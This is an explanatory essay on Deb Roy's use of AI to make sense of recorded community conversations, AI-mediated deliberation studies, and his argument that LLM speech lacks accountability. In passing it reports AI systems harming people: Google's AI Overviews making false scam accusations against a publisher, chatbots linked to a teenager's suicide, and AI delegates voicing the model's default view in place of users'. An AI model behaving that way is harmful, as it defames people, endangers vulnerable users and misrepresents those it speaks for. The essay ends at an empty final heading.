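# Deb Roy on using AI to support public deliberation and make sense of community conversations

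## Who Deb Roy is and how recorded conversations become themes

Deb Roy is a professor of media arts and sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He directs the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, a research group, and is the co-founder and unpaid chief executive of Cortico, a nonprofit. The two organisations record small groups talking about matters such as policing or schools, and build software that helps people find what many of these conversations have in common. Some of that software now uses large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise and write language. Roy wants what people say in these groups to inform public deliberation, which means reasoning together about a shared question to reach a judgment or decision.

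Roy set up the Laboratory for Social Machines at the MIT Media Lab in 2014 and founded Cortico with Russell Stevens and Eugene Yi in 2016. The Center for Constructive Communication grew out of the laboratory, and MIT announced it in January 2021 with over $10 million in commitments (MIT News, *MIT launches Center for Constructive Communication*, 2021). According to *Communication at the Speed of Trust*, the center's account of itself, the center does exploratory research and builds prototypes, while Cortico designs, runs and supports the platform that communities use. The two organizations raise money separately, and their cooperation agreement runs until January 2032. Roy leads both, and nearly all the detailed descriptions of the method come from one or the other, so these sources are more reliable on how the tools work than on the tools' effectiveness.

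### From social media to small groups

Roy came to the method through Twitter. According to Andrew Zaleski's (2021) MIT Technology Review profile, *Better democracy through technology*, Roy's research on how his son learned to speak had convinced him that shared context matters, because parents teach words by talking about things they and the child can both perceive. People posting online about a live television show also have a shared context. In 2008 Roy and a student, Michael Fleischman, founded Bluefin Labs to analyse such posts for networks and advertisers. Twitter bought the company in 2013 for $100 million, and Roy served as its chief media scientist until 2017, according to the center's page *Professor Deb Roy*. Twitter was also the main funder of the Laboratory for Social Machines.

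When the lab turned from television to politics, the shared context was missing. Roy explains why the lab changed direction in *The Internet Could Be So Good. Really.* (2023), an essay for *The Atlantic*. His team had analysed Twitter and mainstream news coverage before the 2016 US presidential election, and concluded that Twitter could not explain why people voted as they did, however much journalists relied on it. The loudest and most polarizing users dominated. Roy blames advertising, arguing that a platform that earns money from attention promotes whatever provokes people, and that most users learn that silence is safest. If he is right, better analysis of the same posts would not have helped, because the people Roy wanted to hear from were not posting.

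In 2017, some of Roy's team went on a listening tour, mostly to find people unlike themselves, particularly in rural and conservative regions. They then tried a "listening box", a kiosk in a New York public library that recorded people's stories and played back other people's. Visitors told far richer stories when a team member sat and listened. The final influence was Kathy Cramer, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had spent years recording open-ended talk among small groups of rural locals. Roy's team stopped recording people one at a time and built a "digital hearth", a device that records a group and lets the facilitator play excerpts from earlier groups during the discussion.

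Facilitators ask for personal experience more than opinion. Roy's reason is that hearing about someone's experience increases mutual respect, while hearing their facts and opinions does not. In the essay, he presents this as proven but gives no figures. Asking about experience also gives everyone something to say, because a person with no position on police budgets can still describe the last time an officer stopped them.

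### The steps, and who does what

Sensemaking is Cortico's term for interpreting recorded conversations by finding themes and patterns and deciding what they mean. Cortico's platform for this began as the Local Voices Network. By November 2023 Cortico was calling it Fora, but its 2026 platform page does not use that name.

A project begins when an organisation, perhaps a city department or a youth group, wants to hear from people. Its organisers recruit the participants. In the Local Voices Network, they looked especially for people whom civic processes tend to miss, and trusted local leaders acted as facilitators, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Large Language Models for Automated Sensemaking*. The groups are small; online conversations about covid in Atlanta in late 2020, for example, had about six to eight people each. The facilitator works through a guide of open-ended prompts. At this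 stage, software does little more than record the conversation and, where there is a digital hearth, play back earlier voices.

The host organisation is responsible for consent. It must tell participants how it may use and share the recording, and Cortico expects it to respond to requests for redaction or removal. Cortico also encourages participants to share only what they would be comfortable having heard on the internet. This is sensible advice, because a recognisable voice is harder to disguise than a survey answer and the method depends on letting strangers hear it. In *What are you doing with conversation records*, Cortico promises not to sell the records or pass participants' data to third parties, although its agreement with host organisations lets it use the data to improve its services and for internal research.

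Software then transcribes the audio. In June 2023 Cortico still combined machine transcription with manual work, but in 2026 its platform page, *A new kind of community conversation*, describes the transcripts as automatic. Participants receive the audio and the transcript.

Next, people choose highlights, which are excerpts of the recorded conversations that matter to the question under study. In *Sensemaking at Cortico* (2023), the nonprofit describes teams of partner staff and community members who listen through a collection and mark the passages that stand out. They need no research training. They can attach a memo, a short note on what struck them, to each highlight, and Cortico's *What is a memo?* suggests returning to these notes later when deciding on labels. The later analysis works on the highlights, so a passage that nobody selects will not count towards any theme.

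The labels are tags, which Cortico calls "codes", and they describe what a highlight is about. Cortico's *What is a Code* gives the example of a speaker who felt isolated in the pandemic but got back in touch with old acquaintances, which might be tagged "loneliness", "reaching out" and "new behaviors". Some tags repeat the speaker's words, while others are interpretations. When a speaker says that their mother was always involved in the school, the suggested tag is "parental influence", but another listener could reasonably have interpreted the remark differently.

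That is why the team agrees on a codebook, a shared list of tags, before the main round of tagging. Members can invent tags as they re-listen to the highlights, though Cortico warns that this may produce dozens. They can also start from concepts they already have in mind, or combine the two approaches. Then they group the tags, and each group's heading becomes a theme. For example, "Frustration", "sadness" and "anxiety" might go under "Climate Emotions". A typical codebook has seven to ten of these groups, according to Cortico. People then go through the highlights and attach the tags, revising the list where it fits badly. Fora stores the tags and draws the charts. Tagging can be a lot of work. In one project, for the climate group Global We, more than 20 people tagged nearly 3,000 highlights.

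The last step is publication, usually in a "voice portal", a public or password-protected website where visitors see the themes as circles or bars and click on one to hear the people who spoke about it. Cortico also lets visitors filter the excerpts by theme and demographic group. The team can tag a highlight "Exclude from Portal" for any reason, so the public may hear only some of the highlights, which are already a selection from the conversations. *Conversation Networks* (2025), a proposal by Roy, Lawrence Lessig and Audrey Tang for linking groups through shared excerpts, describes an example from Newark, New Jersey. Young people there designed and led the conversations and drove the sensemaking, and the Newark Opportunity Youth Network uses the results to train teachers and press decision-makers for policy changes.

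### What the AI suggests and who checks it

The argument for using AI in this process is that it could save time. Around 2022, the MIT Media Lab noted that finding relevant passages and sorting them by theme could take human sensemakers months. Researchers there fine-tuned GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, to identify which part of the conversation guide each speaker was responding to. In *AI-Assisted Sensemaking* (2024), Cortico said that the time and resources involved were putting some partners off, and announced AI help with suggested tags first, then codebooks, then summaries.

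That order deliberately reverses the steps of the process. When an LLM proposes only tags, people have already picked the highlights and agreed on the codebook, so a bad suggestion is a wrong label on an excerpt that anyone can replay. A bad summary would be much harder to catch, because checking it means going back through everything it covers.

Cortico's 2024 announcement described safeguards for AI-suggested tags. The platform would display them differently from human-applied tags, flag them for human review, and show the reviewer why the AI had chosen each tag for its highlight.

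As of mid-2026, Cortico still clearly marks every AI-suggested tag and explains each suggestion, according to its help article *What does AI-assisted sensemaking actually mean in practice*. The article adds that suggestions draw on the team's own codebook. A companion article, *How to suggest codes using AI*, describes the marking as a sparkle icon and a dotted outline. The AI suggests tags only when a sensemaker asks. When it finds no tag that fits, Cortico advises tagging by hand rather than asking again.

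Neither article mentions the flag for review or says that a person must approve a suggested tag before it counts. The missing flag may be only a change of wording, since a suggestion in a dotted outline more or less invites someone to decide on it. The lack of a stated approval requirement matters because users can press a button to request suggestions for every highlight in a collection at once. Someone who does this for 3,000 highlights and then checks each suggestion by listening to the excerpt saves little time, so the temptation to skim will be strong.

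Peter Dizikes (2026), introducing an MIT News *Q&A* with Roy in October, writes that the center designs the process so that participants can check and override the technology's output at each key step. This agrees with the help articles, but it doesn't show how often participants do so. Cortico's platform page now contrasts its tools with "AI that digests and summarizes human speech", which is somewhat inconsistent with the summaries planned in 2024.

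### Choosing a police chief in Madison

The best-documented use of the method came before any of these AI features. In September 2019 the police chief of Madison, Wisconsin, Mike Koval, abruptly resigned. Relations between police and residents were already bad after the killing of a Black teenager in 2015 and the beating of another by an officer a few months before Koval left. The Police and Fire Commission, a board of five residents, was responsible for choosing his successor. It planned public listening sessions and also turned to the Local Voices Network. The City of Madison's *Public Statement of the Board of Police and Fire Commissioners* explains that the board wanted to reach people who would be more comfortable speaking in a small group.

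Facilitators asked residents, many from neighbourhoods that officials seldom heard from, whether they trusted or feared the police, how they had seen officers treat children and adults, and what training officers should have. According to Zaleski, MIT researchers then used machine-learning tools on hundreds of hours of audio to define topics and reduce long stretches of talk to snippets of text. They highlighted the insights of 48 people in 31 conversations. Recurring concerns became the basis for interview questions, and three of the six final questions put to the four finalists came directly from the conversations.

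Zaleski's version, in which 48 is the number of people whose words somebody picked out, is more likely than Cortico's. Cortico's *City of Madison Police and Fire Commission* describes small-group conversations "with 48 residents", as if that were everyone who took part, but 48 people spread over 31 conversations would average fewer than two per group. The Urban Libraries Council's *Local Voices Network* gives an earlier count of 382 participants in 80 Madison conversations, or nearly five per conversation. At that rate, 31 conversations would have involved about 150 people.

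The commission's own statements support the main claim but don't include the count of three in six. The Madison Police and Fire Commission said in December 2020 that it had taken questions for a videotaped part of the interviews from public input, specifically the Local Voices Network's work, and another question from a city survey with 725 responses. In a second statement, which WisPolitics published as *Madison Board of Police and Fire Commissioners* (2020), the commission added that the network had sent summaries and suggested questions. So residents supplied the concerns, the network's analysts turned them into questions, and the commissioners chose which to ask. Deliberation in the strict sense took place only among the five commissioners. They also had input from town halls, radio call-ins and written comments, and no one can say whether they would have hired a different chief without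 the recordings.

The Madison case also provides little evidence about LLMs, because the interviews took place two years before ChatGPT appeared and the Local Voices Network still relied largely on human sensemakers, even if machine learning gave the researchers some help. The case does support asking people about their experiences. Jacquelyn Boggess, one of the commissioners, told Zaleski that people at town halls usually say whom to pick, whereas these residents described their lives and what they needed, which she found much more helpful. Their stories gave her a better idea of what to ask a candidate, but she would have needed a representative survey to learn how many people in Madison shared the same worry.

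## Should AI assist people in deliberation or stand in for them?

In Madison, residents supplied the stories and five commissioners deliberated. Roy wants to connect storytelling and deliberation more closely. His fullest explanation of how to do this is in *Conversation Networks*, a 2025 essay he wrote with Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. The three want AI to help people talk to one another. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have gone further, building AI that drafts a group's joint position or takes part on behalf of someone who is absent. Some of their results are good enough that the limits Roy would place on AI need justification.

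### A network made of recorded speech

*Conversation Networks* splits the work of building a community into bridging, listening and deliberation. Bridging means bringing people together across a divide. Listening is mainly a job for leaders, who need to hear more than the usual voices. Roy, Lessig and Tang think a network as convenient as social media could support all three if it replaced posts with excerpts from recorded group conversations, shared with the speakers' consent.

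When two groups in a town distrust each other, an open-microphone meeting may make matters worse because people perform for the crowd. The essay proposes instead that each group hold a facilitated conversation among its own members and then listen to excerpts from the other's. Some research supports this. *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication* (Overney, 2025), a paper from Roy's center, cites a study in which personal stories about harm increased respect across moral divides, and other work suggesting that a voice humanises a speaker more than text does.

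The essay illustrates the idea with three projects, none of which is yet the full network. Readers can easily miss where it stops describing a project and starts describing what the authors want the project to become.

vTaiwan is a consultation process for national issues. People meet to identify the questions, then vote on short statements in Polis, a tool that groups participants by how they vote and finds statements with support across the groups. Smaller facilitated meetings turn the results into recommendations. Roy, Lessig and Tang propose recording the meetings and linking excerpts to the Polis statements, so that people could hear the discussion behind a vote. Their description of officials turning the results into policy now looks too optimistic. According to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, the project no longer has direct government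 support. Five to seven active volunteers run it, and events draw about 50 people. The volunteers have no figures on how many policies they have shaped, although some of their feedback reached a human rights commission's recommendations on a draft AI law.

Newark Youth Voices comes closest to a working conversation network. Cortico's *Newark Opportunity Youth Network* reports that 572 young people took part in more than 70 conversations, which others can listen to through a portal. According to Chalkbeat's *Students need mental health support, a sense of belonging* (2024), the organisers wanted to find the causes of chronic absenteeism from school, and they put only first names in the portal to protect the speakers, who were aged 14 to 24. The findings have reached school boards and the teacher-recruitment organisation Teach for America, according to Cortico's *Youth voices in action*, though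 this doesn't mean that any board has changed its policy. The project currently does listening and advocacy, and the essay proposes importing excerpts into Polis as a starting point for deliberation.

Deliberations.US hosts deliberations on topics such as the electoral college and money in politics. Participants watch videos of under five minutes, join small, demographically balanced groups on a video platform called Frankly, and answer questions about their attitudes before and after. The proposal is to record the groups and pass the recordings to Cortico's platform, so that outsiders could hear how a group reached its recommendations.

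These additions all require moving data between platforms that did not work together when the essay appeared. The essay therefore calls for open standards, public specifications for how tools describe and exchange data. The research organisation Metagov has been working on such standards since 2024, and Tang co-leads one of its working groups. Metagov's 2026 *Project Update* reports more than 30 teams and individuals, a draft of a shared vocabulary for deliberation data, and a first implementation by two organisations, StartinBlox and Open Source Politics. It does not name Cortico or Frankly as implementers, so the links proposed for Newark and Deliberations.US probably do not exist yet.

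### The jobs Roy gives to AI

Roy, Lessig and Tang endorse four uses of AI in such a network. It can widen participation by giving people support and learning materials, whatever their expertise. It can also spread practices that worked in one community to others, point organisers to perspectives they have overlooked, and take over repetitive work.

The authors argue that AI in a citizens' assembly, where randomly selected residents study an issue and make recommendations, should not cut off direct conversation between people. It should refuse any task that requires a subjective judgment about what other people feel or want. People should take responsibility for decisions, including those AI has shaped. Non-experts should be able to audit the systems' performance, and communities should control the AI they use, so that power does not collect in a few hands. The authors fear a gradual slide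 towards an "Avatar State", in which AI representatives take part in public life on citizens' behalf.

Roy's worries were different in February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. In a post for Cortico, *ChatGPT & Beyond*, he looked forward to better search, automatic summaries, faster sensemaking and help with writing conversation guides. He saw bias as the main danger. A model trained on the internet under-represents people who are seldom heard there, so using it to interpret community conversations could silence them a second time. He also predicted a "tsunami of artificial talk and artificial listening", which he thought would make Cortico's mission more valuable.

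Better training data might fix bias, but it would not answer the 2025 objection, because even a model that predicted everyone's wishes perfectly would leave people out of the conversation. Roy's talks make the same argument as the essay. The programme entry for his plenary at the Collective Intelligence 2025 conference, ACM's *Building Civic Infrastructure for the Age of AI*, describes his research as designing human-AI systems that build "civic muscle". The essay uses that phrase for the skills and habits of participation, which people presumably do not acquire when a machine participates for them. TEDxMidAtlantic's advertisement for another talk mentions small "circles of trust" supported by carefully designed AI tools. Tang (2026) described the shared position as AI "on tap, not on top" when speaking at MIT in May.

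### The case for AI mediation

The best evidence for giving AI a larger role comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist of public reasoning. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants worked in groups of about five but never spoke to one another. Each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One LLM drafted many candidate statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system used these predictions to simulate a ranked-choice election. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner in writing, and the system produced revised versions for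 another vote.

In 75 of the groups, a randomly chosen member acted as a rival mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they were not professionals, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a skilled facilitator.

The effect on opinions is more impressive. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on either side of a question, and this gap widened by about eight points on average after deliberation. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A demographically representative virtual assembly of 200 people produced similar gains, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, though not on Brexit. The machine's statements also reflected minority opinions. In the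 researchers' text analysis, these had a weight of 29% in the first statements, matching the minority's average share of the group, and 36% after participants submitted critiques.

In a comparison condition, people read and rated each other's written opinions, and agreement did not change. The paper's summary calls this a direct, "unmediated" exchange of views, but the participants never talked with each other, so the result doesn't show that conversation fails where the machine succeeds. The experiment did not include Roy's preferred alternative, a facilitated group talking aloud. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in the rounds that human mediators won, so the benefit may come from having any mediator, human or AI.

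*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) makes the wider case for AI mediation. It starts from the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", that mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. A national vote counts everyone equally but doesn't make anyone think the issue through, while a citizens' assembly gets only a few people to do so. AI could ease the conflict because it can read a thousand opinions, which a human mediator can't. In the paper's example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI writes a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for all the clusters together, and residents can inspect the statements at every level. This is still a proposal, and the original experiments used groups of no more than five. Tessler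 and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups might get bland statements, and that it is already difficult to check whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions reflects what people wrote.

Their best argument concerns the people who don't take part. Comparisons between face-to-face and digital deliberation tend to count the benefits to participants, such as trust and empathy, but not what the many other people affected by a policy lose by being left out. Technology may help include more of them. *The ecosystem of deliberative technologies for public input*, from Harvard's Ash Center, reports that Bowling Green, Kentucky, engaged 10% of its population by using Polis to collect views and a Google AI tool to analyse them. By contrast, Newark's recorded conversations took two years to reach 572 young people.

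### Interviews, simulations and delegates

AI can also reach people who would never attend an event. An AI interviewer can question thousands of them separately, each at a convenient time, and Roy, Lessig and Tang note that organisations already use such interviews to study public opinion. AI could go further and simulate the respondents. The essay cites a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, in which simulations built from interviews accurately predicted the attitudes and behaviour of the people interviewed. A city could ask simulated residents about a proposal when real residents have no time to read it.

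People who are simulated usually cannot see or correct the statements generated for them. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this on a public platform where an AI agent interviews its user and stores what it learns. The agent can then join deliberations unattended, write an opinion for the user and rank possible consensus statements. The user can edit any of this later, and a weekly email points out something the agent did that may need checking.

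The early results are discouraging. Opinions that agents wrote unattended were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the interview-based opinions, although there were only 33 of these. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unattended opinions opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's default view instead of the user's. Users could have corrected this, but only eight of the 91 whose agents had submitted opinions had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but given how alike the opinions were, it's more likely that most weren't checking them.

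### Scale, contact and the value of arguing

Roy's approach and the Habermas Machine both put technology between people, so the dispute is not simply about scale against direct contact. In Roy's conversation networks, someone who hears an excerpt from another group's conversation cannot answer the speaker. This can be an advantage, since Overney notes that meeting other views at a distance may keep political identities from flaring up. The main difference is that people in a conversation network hear a particular person's voice, while those using the Habermas Machine read a text that no member of the group wrote.

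There is some room for compromise. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before showing them to a group, which would leave the group free to talk. But this would still break one of Roy's rules, because the machine predicts which statements each person would prefer, and that is a judgment about what other people want. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election based on those predictions contributed most to its success. A version that stayed within the essay's limits would probably lose much of its advantage.

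The deeper disagreement is about whether working through differences is a burden or the purpose of deliberation. Roy, Lessig and Tang see learning to do it as integral to deliberation, so a tool that spares people the effort also takes away the benefit. Tessler and colleagues open with the reform of the rules for allocating donor kidneys in the United States, where public consultation led to a widely praised result but took 20 years, a delay that was plainly a burden for patients on the waiting list.

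Each side seems right about some cases. Faster drafting helps a political party that needs a platform its members can accept. But when two halves of a town have to go on living together, a text they both endorse may not be worth much without some trust between them. Tessler and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction and concede that a lack of trust could undermine a policy that everyone supports in principle.

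The Habermas Machine also leaves some of the deliberation to its users. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that writing critiques pushes participants to consider the reasons behind a position. An AI delegate removes even that work. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences through reasoned exchange, and that they do not know whether it can do so for someone who wasn't there. On this question, the Habermas Machine is closer to Roy's ideal than to Habermolt.

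Some critics object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation structured towards consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against the free exchange he had in mind. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear account of what a group still disagrees about. That is a fair answer, provided the system's designers reward such accounts as well as statements that win agreement.

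### Can AI find patterns without interpreting them?

Roy, Lessig and Tang would let AI highlight patterns, which they treat as a fairly objective task, and leave interpretation to people. In practice the two are hard to separate, because reporting a theme requires first deciding which remarks belong together and that their resemblance matters. Tagging raises the same problem, since an LLM that suggests "anxiety" for a highlight is judging what the speaker felt, which the essay, taken literally, forbids.

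The same thing happens at vTaiwan. Its volunteers use LLMs to interpret votes by examining the statements that each Polis group accepted or rejected and identifying the values and assumptions behind those choices. Even editing a comment's tone can change its meaning. When the volunteers used AI to remove emotional wording from comments, it replaced one Mandarin word with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters". The word can mean either an ordinary driver or someone who withdraws cash for fraudsters, and local participants found the replacement confusing.

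Giving all the interpretation back to people would not make it neutral, since Overney lists analysts' personal perspectives among the biases in this kind of work. vTaiwan's experience suggests two more practical rules. One, in People Powered's account, is to ask whether the result of a task depends on who does it. The choice of themes does, while a transcript mostly does not. The other is to have participants vote on whether an AI summary accurately describes what their side believes. This would let AI interpret people's views as long as those people can reject the result. Cortico's sensemakers can overrule a suggested tag, but they are not always the people who spoke.

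### Design and use

Checks like these only work if people use them. In *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, González-Bailón (2026) argues that the design of an information system cannot guarantee what purpose it serves, because people decide how to use it. Her examples include social media, which was once expected to liberate people but ended up keeping them on their feeds. She is not writing about Roy, but her objection applies to him, since he wants to rearrange the elements that made social media powerful and use them for better ends. A city department could run a conversation network flawlessly and then play only the excerpts that favour a decision it has already made.

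Roy, Lessig and Tang accept part of this. They write that technology alone is "no panacea" and call for training in facilitation, listening and weighing evidence, along with a culture of accountability. These measures are sensible, but they make the programme slower and more expensive than software alone, and so harder to extend to people who are left out of deliberation.

The objection applies at least as strongly to AI mediation. Tessler and colleagues intend the machine's statements as proposals that participants can criticise or reject, but a council short of time could treat the first draft as the public's verdict. Hardly any of Habermolt's users corrected their agents, though they could at any time.

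## Roy's warning about words that no one answers for

If a Habermolt agent wrote a careless or false opinion unattended, it would be hard to say whose mistake it was. Roy argued in a February 2026 essay for *The Atlantic* that the same difficulty arises wherever people let LLMs speak. In October he proposed, as a remedy, that someone should be answerable for every text in public life. He means that a person takes responsibility for the words and others can hold that person to them.

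Roy grants that LLMs have real linguistic competence, but he says that making them more accurate, or aligning them better with human values, would not solve the problem of words that no one answers for.

### The argument of "Words Without Consequence"

Roy (2026), in *Words Without Consequence*, starts from what people risk when they speak. His argument has five steps:

1. Speaking commits the speaker, who can lose something if a claim proves false or a promise goes unkept.
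2. An LLM has nothing to lose, because its operators can copy it, merge it with another model or delete it.
3. An LLM's apologies and promises therefore succeed as acts but bind no one.
4. People who grow used to such speech come to expect less of speakers.
5. Deliberation depends on that expectation, since people who reason together have to rely on what the others say.

If all five hold, fluent machine speech harms deliberation even when every sentence of it is true.

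Roy thinks an LLM has nothing to lose because a penalty needs a target. In a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by MIT News, he says that social disapproval, legal punishment and damage to a reputation all presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". Developers do retrain models that misbehave and withdraw the worst. One could call that a penalty, but it looks more like repairing a product than punishing a speaker, and copies of the old version may still be running elsewhere.

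Much of Roy's argument depends on a prediction that people will come to expect less. He writes that they are learning to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". But text that is easy to produce might instead make readers more suspicious and keener to know who is behind it. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, for example, reopened to submissions after saying that it could separate human stories from machine-written ones well enough, so its editors had tightened their standards. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, add that nobody knows how long the magazine's method will keep working.

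Suspicion would also harm deliberation, because sincere people find it harder to get a hearing when readers doubt everyone. Roy could therefore be right to expect harm even if he is wrong about how it comes about.

### What Roy changed his mind about

Roy used to think that LLMs lacked a different thing, physical experience. He built his tenure case at MIT on language grounding, the idea that the meanings of words are tied to bodies and surroundings. On this view, a system that only processed text would not understand "heavy" because it had never lifted anything. Roy told Dizikes that he became obsessed with finding the limits of what ChatGPT could do and couldn't find them, which sent him back to the philosophy of AI.

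In the *Atlantic* essay, Roy's focus shifts from machines' lack of a body to their lack of exposure to consequences. A robot with cameras and hands might meet the earlier requirement by learning what "heavy" means, but it would still not face consequences if its maker could restore it from a backup after it lied to someone.

Roy's revised position is much harder for advances in AI to undermine. Each better model weakened the earlier claim that text alone cannot yield linguistic competence, but a model still has nothing to lose, however good its answers become. But because Roy now grants that the machine's words are competent, he gives up the easy argument that they are empty noise and has to show that competent speech does harm when no one is accountable for it.

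### Apologies that work and bind no one

Roy draws on J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), to explain what is odd about a chatbot's apology. Austin studied utterances that do something instead of describing something. For example, a person who says "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise by saying it.

Austin distinguished two ways for such an act to go wrong. In a misfire, the act never takes place. If someone without the authority to do so pronounces a couple married, the couple are still single. In an abuse, the act takes place but the speaker is insincere, as when a borrower promises to repay a loan without intending to. The borrower has still made a promise, and the lender can demand the money.

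On Roy's account, a chatbot's apology isn't a misfire, because it succeeds as an apology. It is closer to what Austin calls an abuse, but still a poor match, because a chatbot's promise to be more careful next time binds nobody. Austin's insincere borrower is still bound by the promise, which is why the lender has a grievance.

A follower of Austin could dispute this, because Austin also required that the person performing an act be the right person to perform it. Perhaps an LLM has no more standing to promise than a passer-by has to conduct a wedding. Its promises would then be void and count as misfires after all. The problem would be ordinary confusion about what a chatbot can do, which a clear label might fix.

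Roy answers that disclosure does not stop people from treating a chatbot as a speaker. He cites the precedent of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

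The anecdote shows that people can respond socially to a program even when they know the facts about it. It doesn't show that they would rely on its word, since someone can confide in a machine and still refuse to lend money on its promise to repay.

Another weakness of disclosure is that a label can identify the machine without identifying anyone responsible for it. Tameez (2026), in *Who answers for an AI journalist?*, quotes the journalist Alberto Puliafito on "Dr." Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter. Bloom's title is now "AI Research Agent" instead of "Dr." The new description is more honest, but readers still have no named person to write to when a story is wrong.

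### Two courts that looked for someone to answer

The company is the obvious candidate to answer for an LLM's words. Roy draws on Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that people who hand a decision to a machine remain responsible for it. Roy thinks LLMs spread this responsibility thin, because the developer, the business that deploys the model and the user can each say the others are responsible. Courts have begun to test that claim.

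On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) recounts that an overview had falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under shifting names. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court denied Google the protection it has long had for ordinary search results because the overviews were in their own words and contained claims found in no source, and because treating them like search results would have left victims without a legal remedy. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims.

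The point about remedies is awkward for Roy because the judges saw the kind of gap he describes and treated it as a reason to hold Google liable. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), they also rejected Google's argument that users should check the facts themselves, which would have shifted some of the responsibility to them.

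Still, the Munich case was easy in one respect. Google built the model, ran the service and published the result, so there was no other business to blame. Security Management reports that the ruling is not final and that Google has announced an appeal.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia filed a lawsuit in Florida against Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI service, along with its two founders and Google. The developers argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covered the chatbots' output.

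In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. In her order, quoted by Legal Newsline, Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by an LLM are speech. She was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, and she let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged part in developing the technology. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and allowed others to proceed, including wrongful death. The case went ahead against several defendants, but the parties later settled on confidential terms, so no court decided how to divide responsibility among the defendants.

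Neither court needed to find a speaker in Roy's sense. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) explains that, for Garcia's lawyers, the core issue was whether the LLM was a defective product. A manufacturer is responsible for faulty brakes even though no speech is involved. The Munich judges treated the overviews as Google's own content and held Google responsible for them, but Security Management notes that the judges gave the overviews no free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced them.

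Some free-speech advocates think this goes too far. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises Conway for her cursory analysis of the company's First Amendment defence, which was that free-speech law had long blocked such claims against other media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. If later judges agree with these critics, companies could in some cases claim free-speech protection for sentences that nobody at the company chose, which would be close to what Roy fears.

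So Roy overstates the difficulty of holding someone responsible when a chatbot defames a business or contributes to a death, because someone has suffered a recognisable injury and there is a company worth suing. His claim holds up better for the large volume of machine speech that injures nobody in particular, such as a hollow apology or a made-up opinion in a public consultation. Liability also gives him only part of what he wants. A court can make Google stop repeating a falsehood, but no one at Google made the accusation, so no one can explain why they believed it or admit they were careless.

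### Ghostwriters and press offices

Long before LLMs, people delivered words they had not written. Politicians read out speeches their speechwriters wrote, and press offices express regret on behalf of whole departments. If Roy's test required the person who wrote the words to answer for them, much public speech would already fail it.

Ghostwriting is a weak objection to Roy's October proposal, which is about who answers for a text, regardless of who or what wrote it. A politician who delivers someone else's speech can still lose votes over it. An official who reads an AI-drafted letter, signs it and takes the complaints also meets the proposal's standard.

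Roy's rule is harder to apply to institutional statements. When a department "regrets the delay", perhaps no individual regrets anything. Yet the department can lose money and public trust, and it will probably outlast everyone who works there, so it is a fairly good example of a continuous agent. If Roy accepts that an institution can answer for words, then Google can answer for AI Overviews, and much of the problem is getting liability law right. If he insists on a human being, he must also object to many official statements that people have lived with for generations.

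The stricter reading seems closer to what Roy wants, since Dizikes says that in the center's own process a person is ultimately responsible for every public comment. The best argument for it is that LLMs make it much easier for institutions to issue empty statements, which they already did. Until recently, an employee had to write even the emptiest official apology, and might have asked whether it was true.

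### The avatar state

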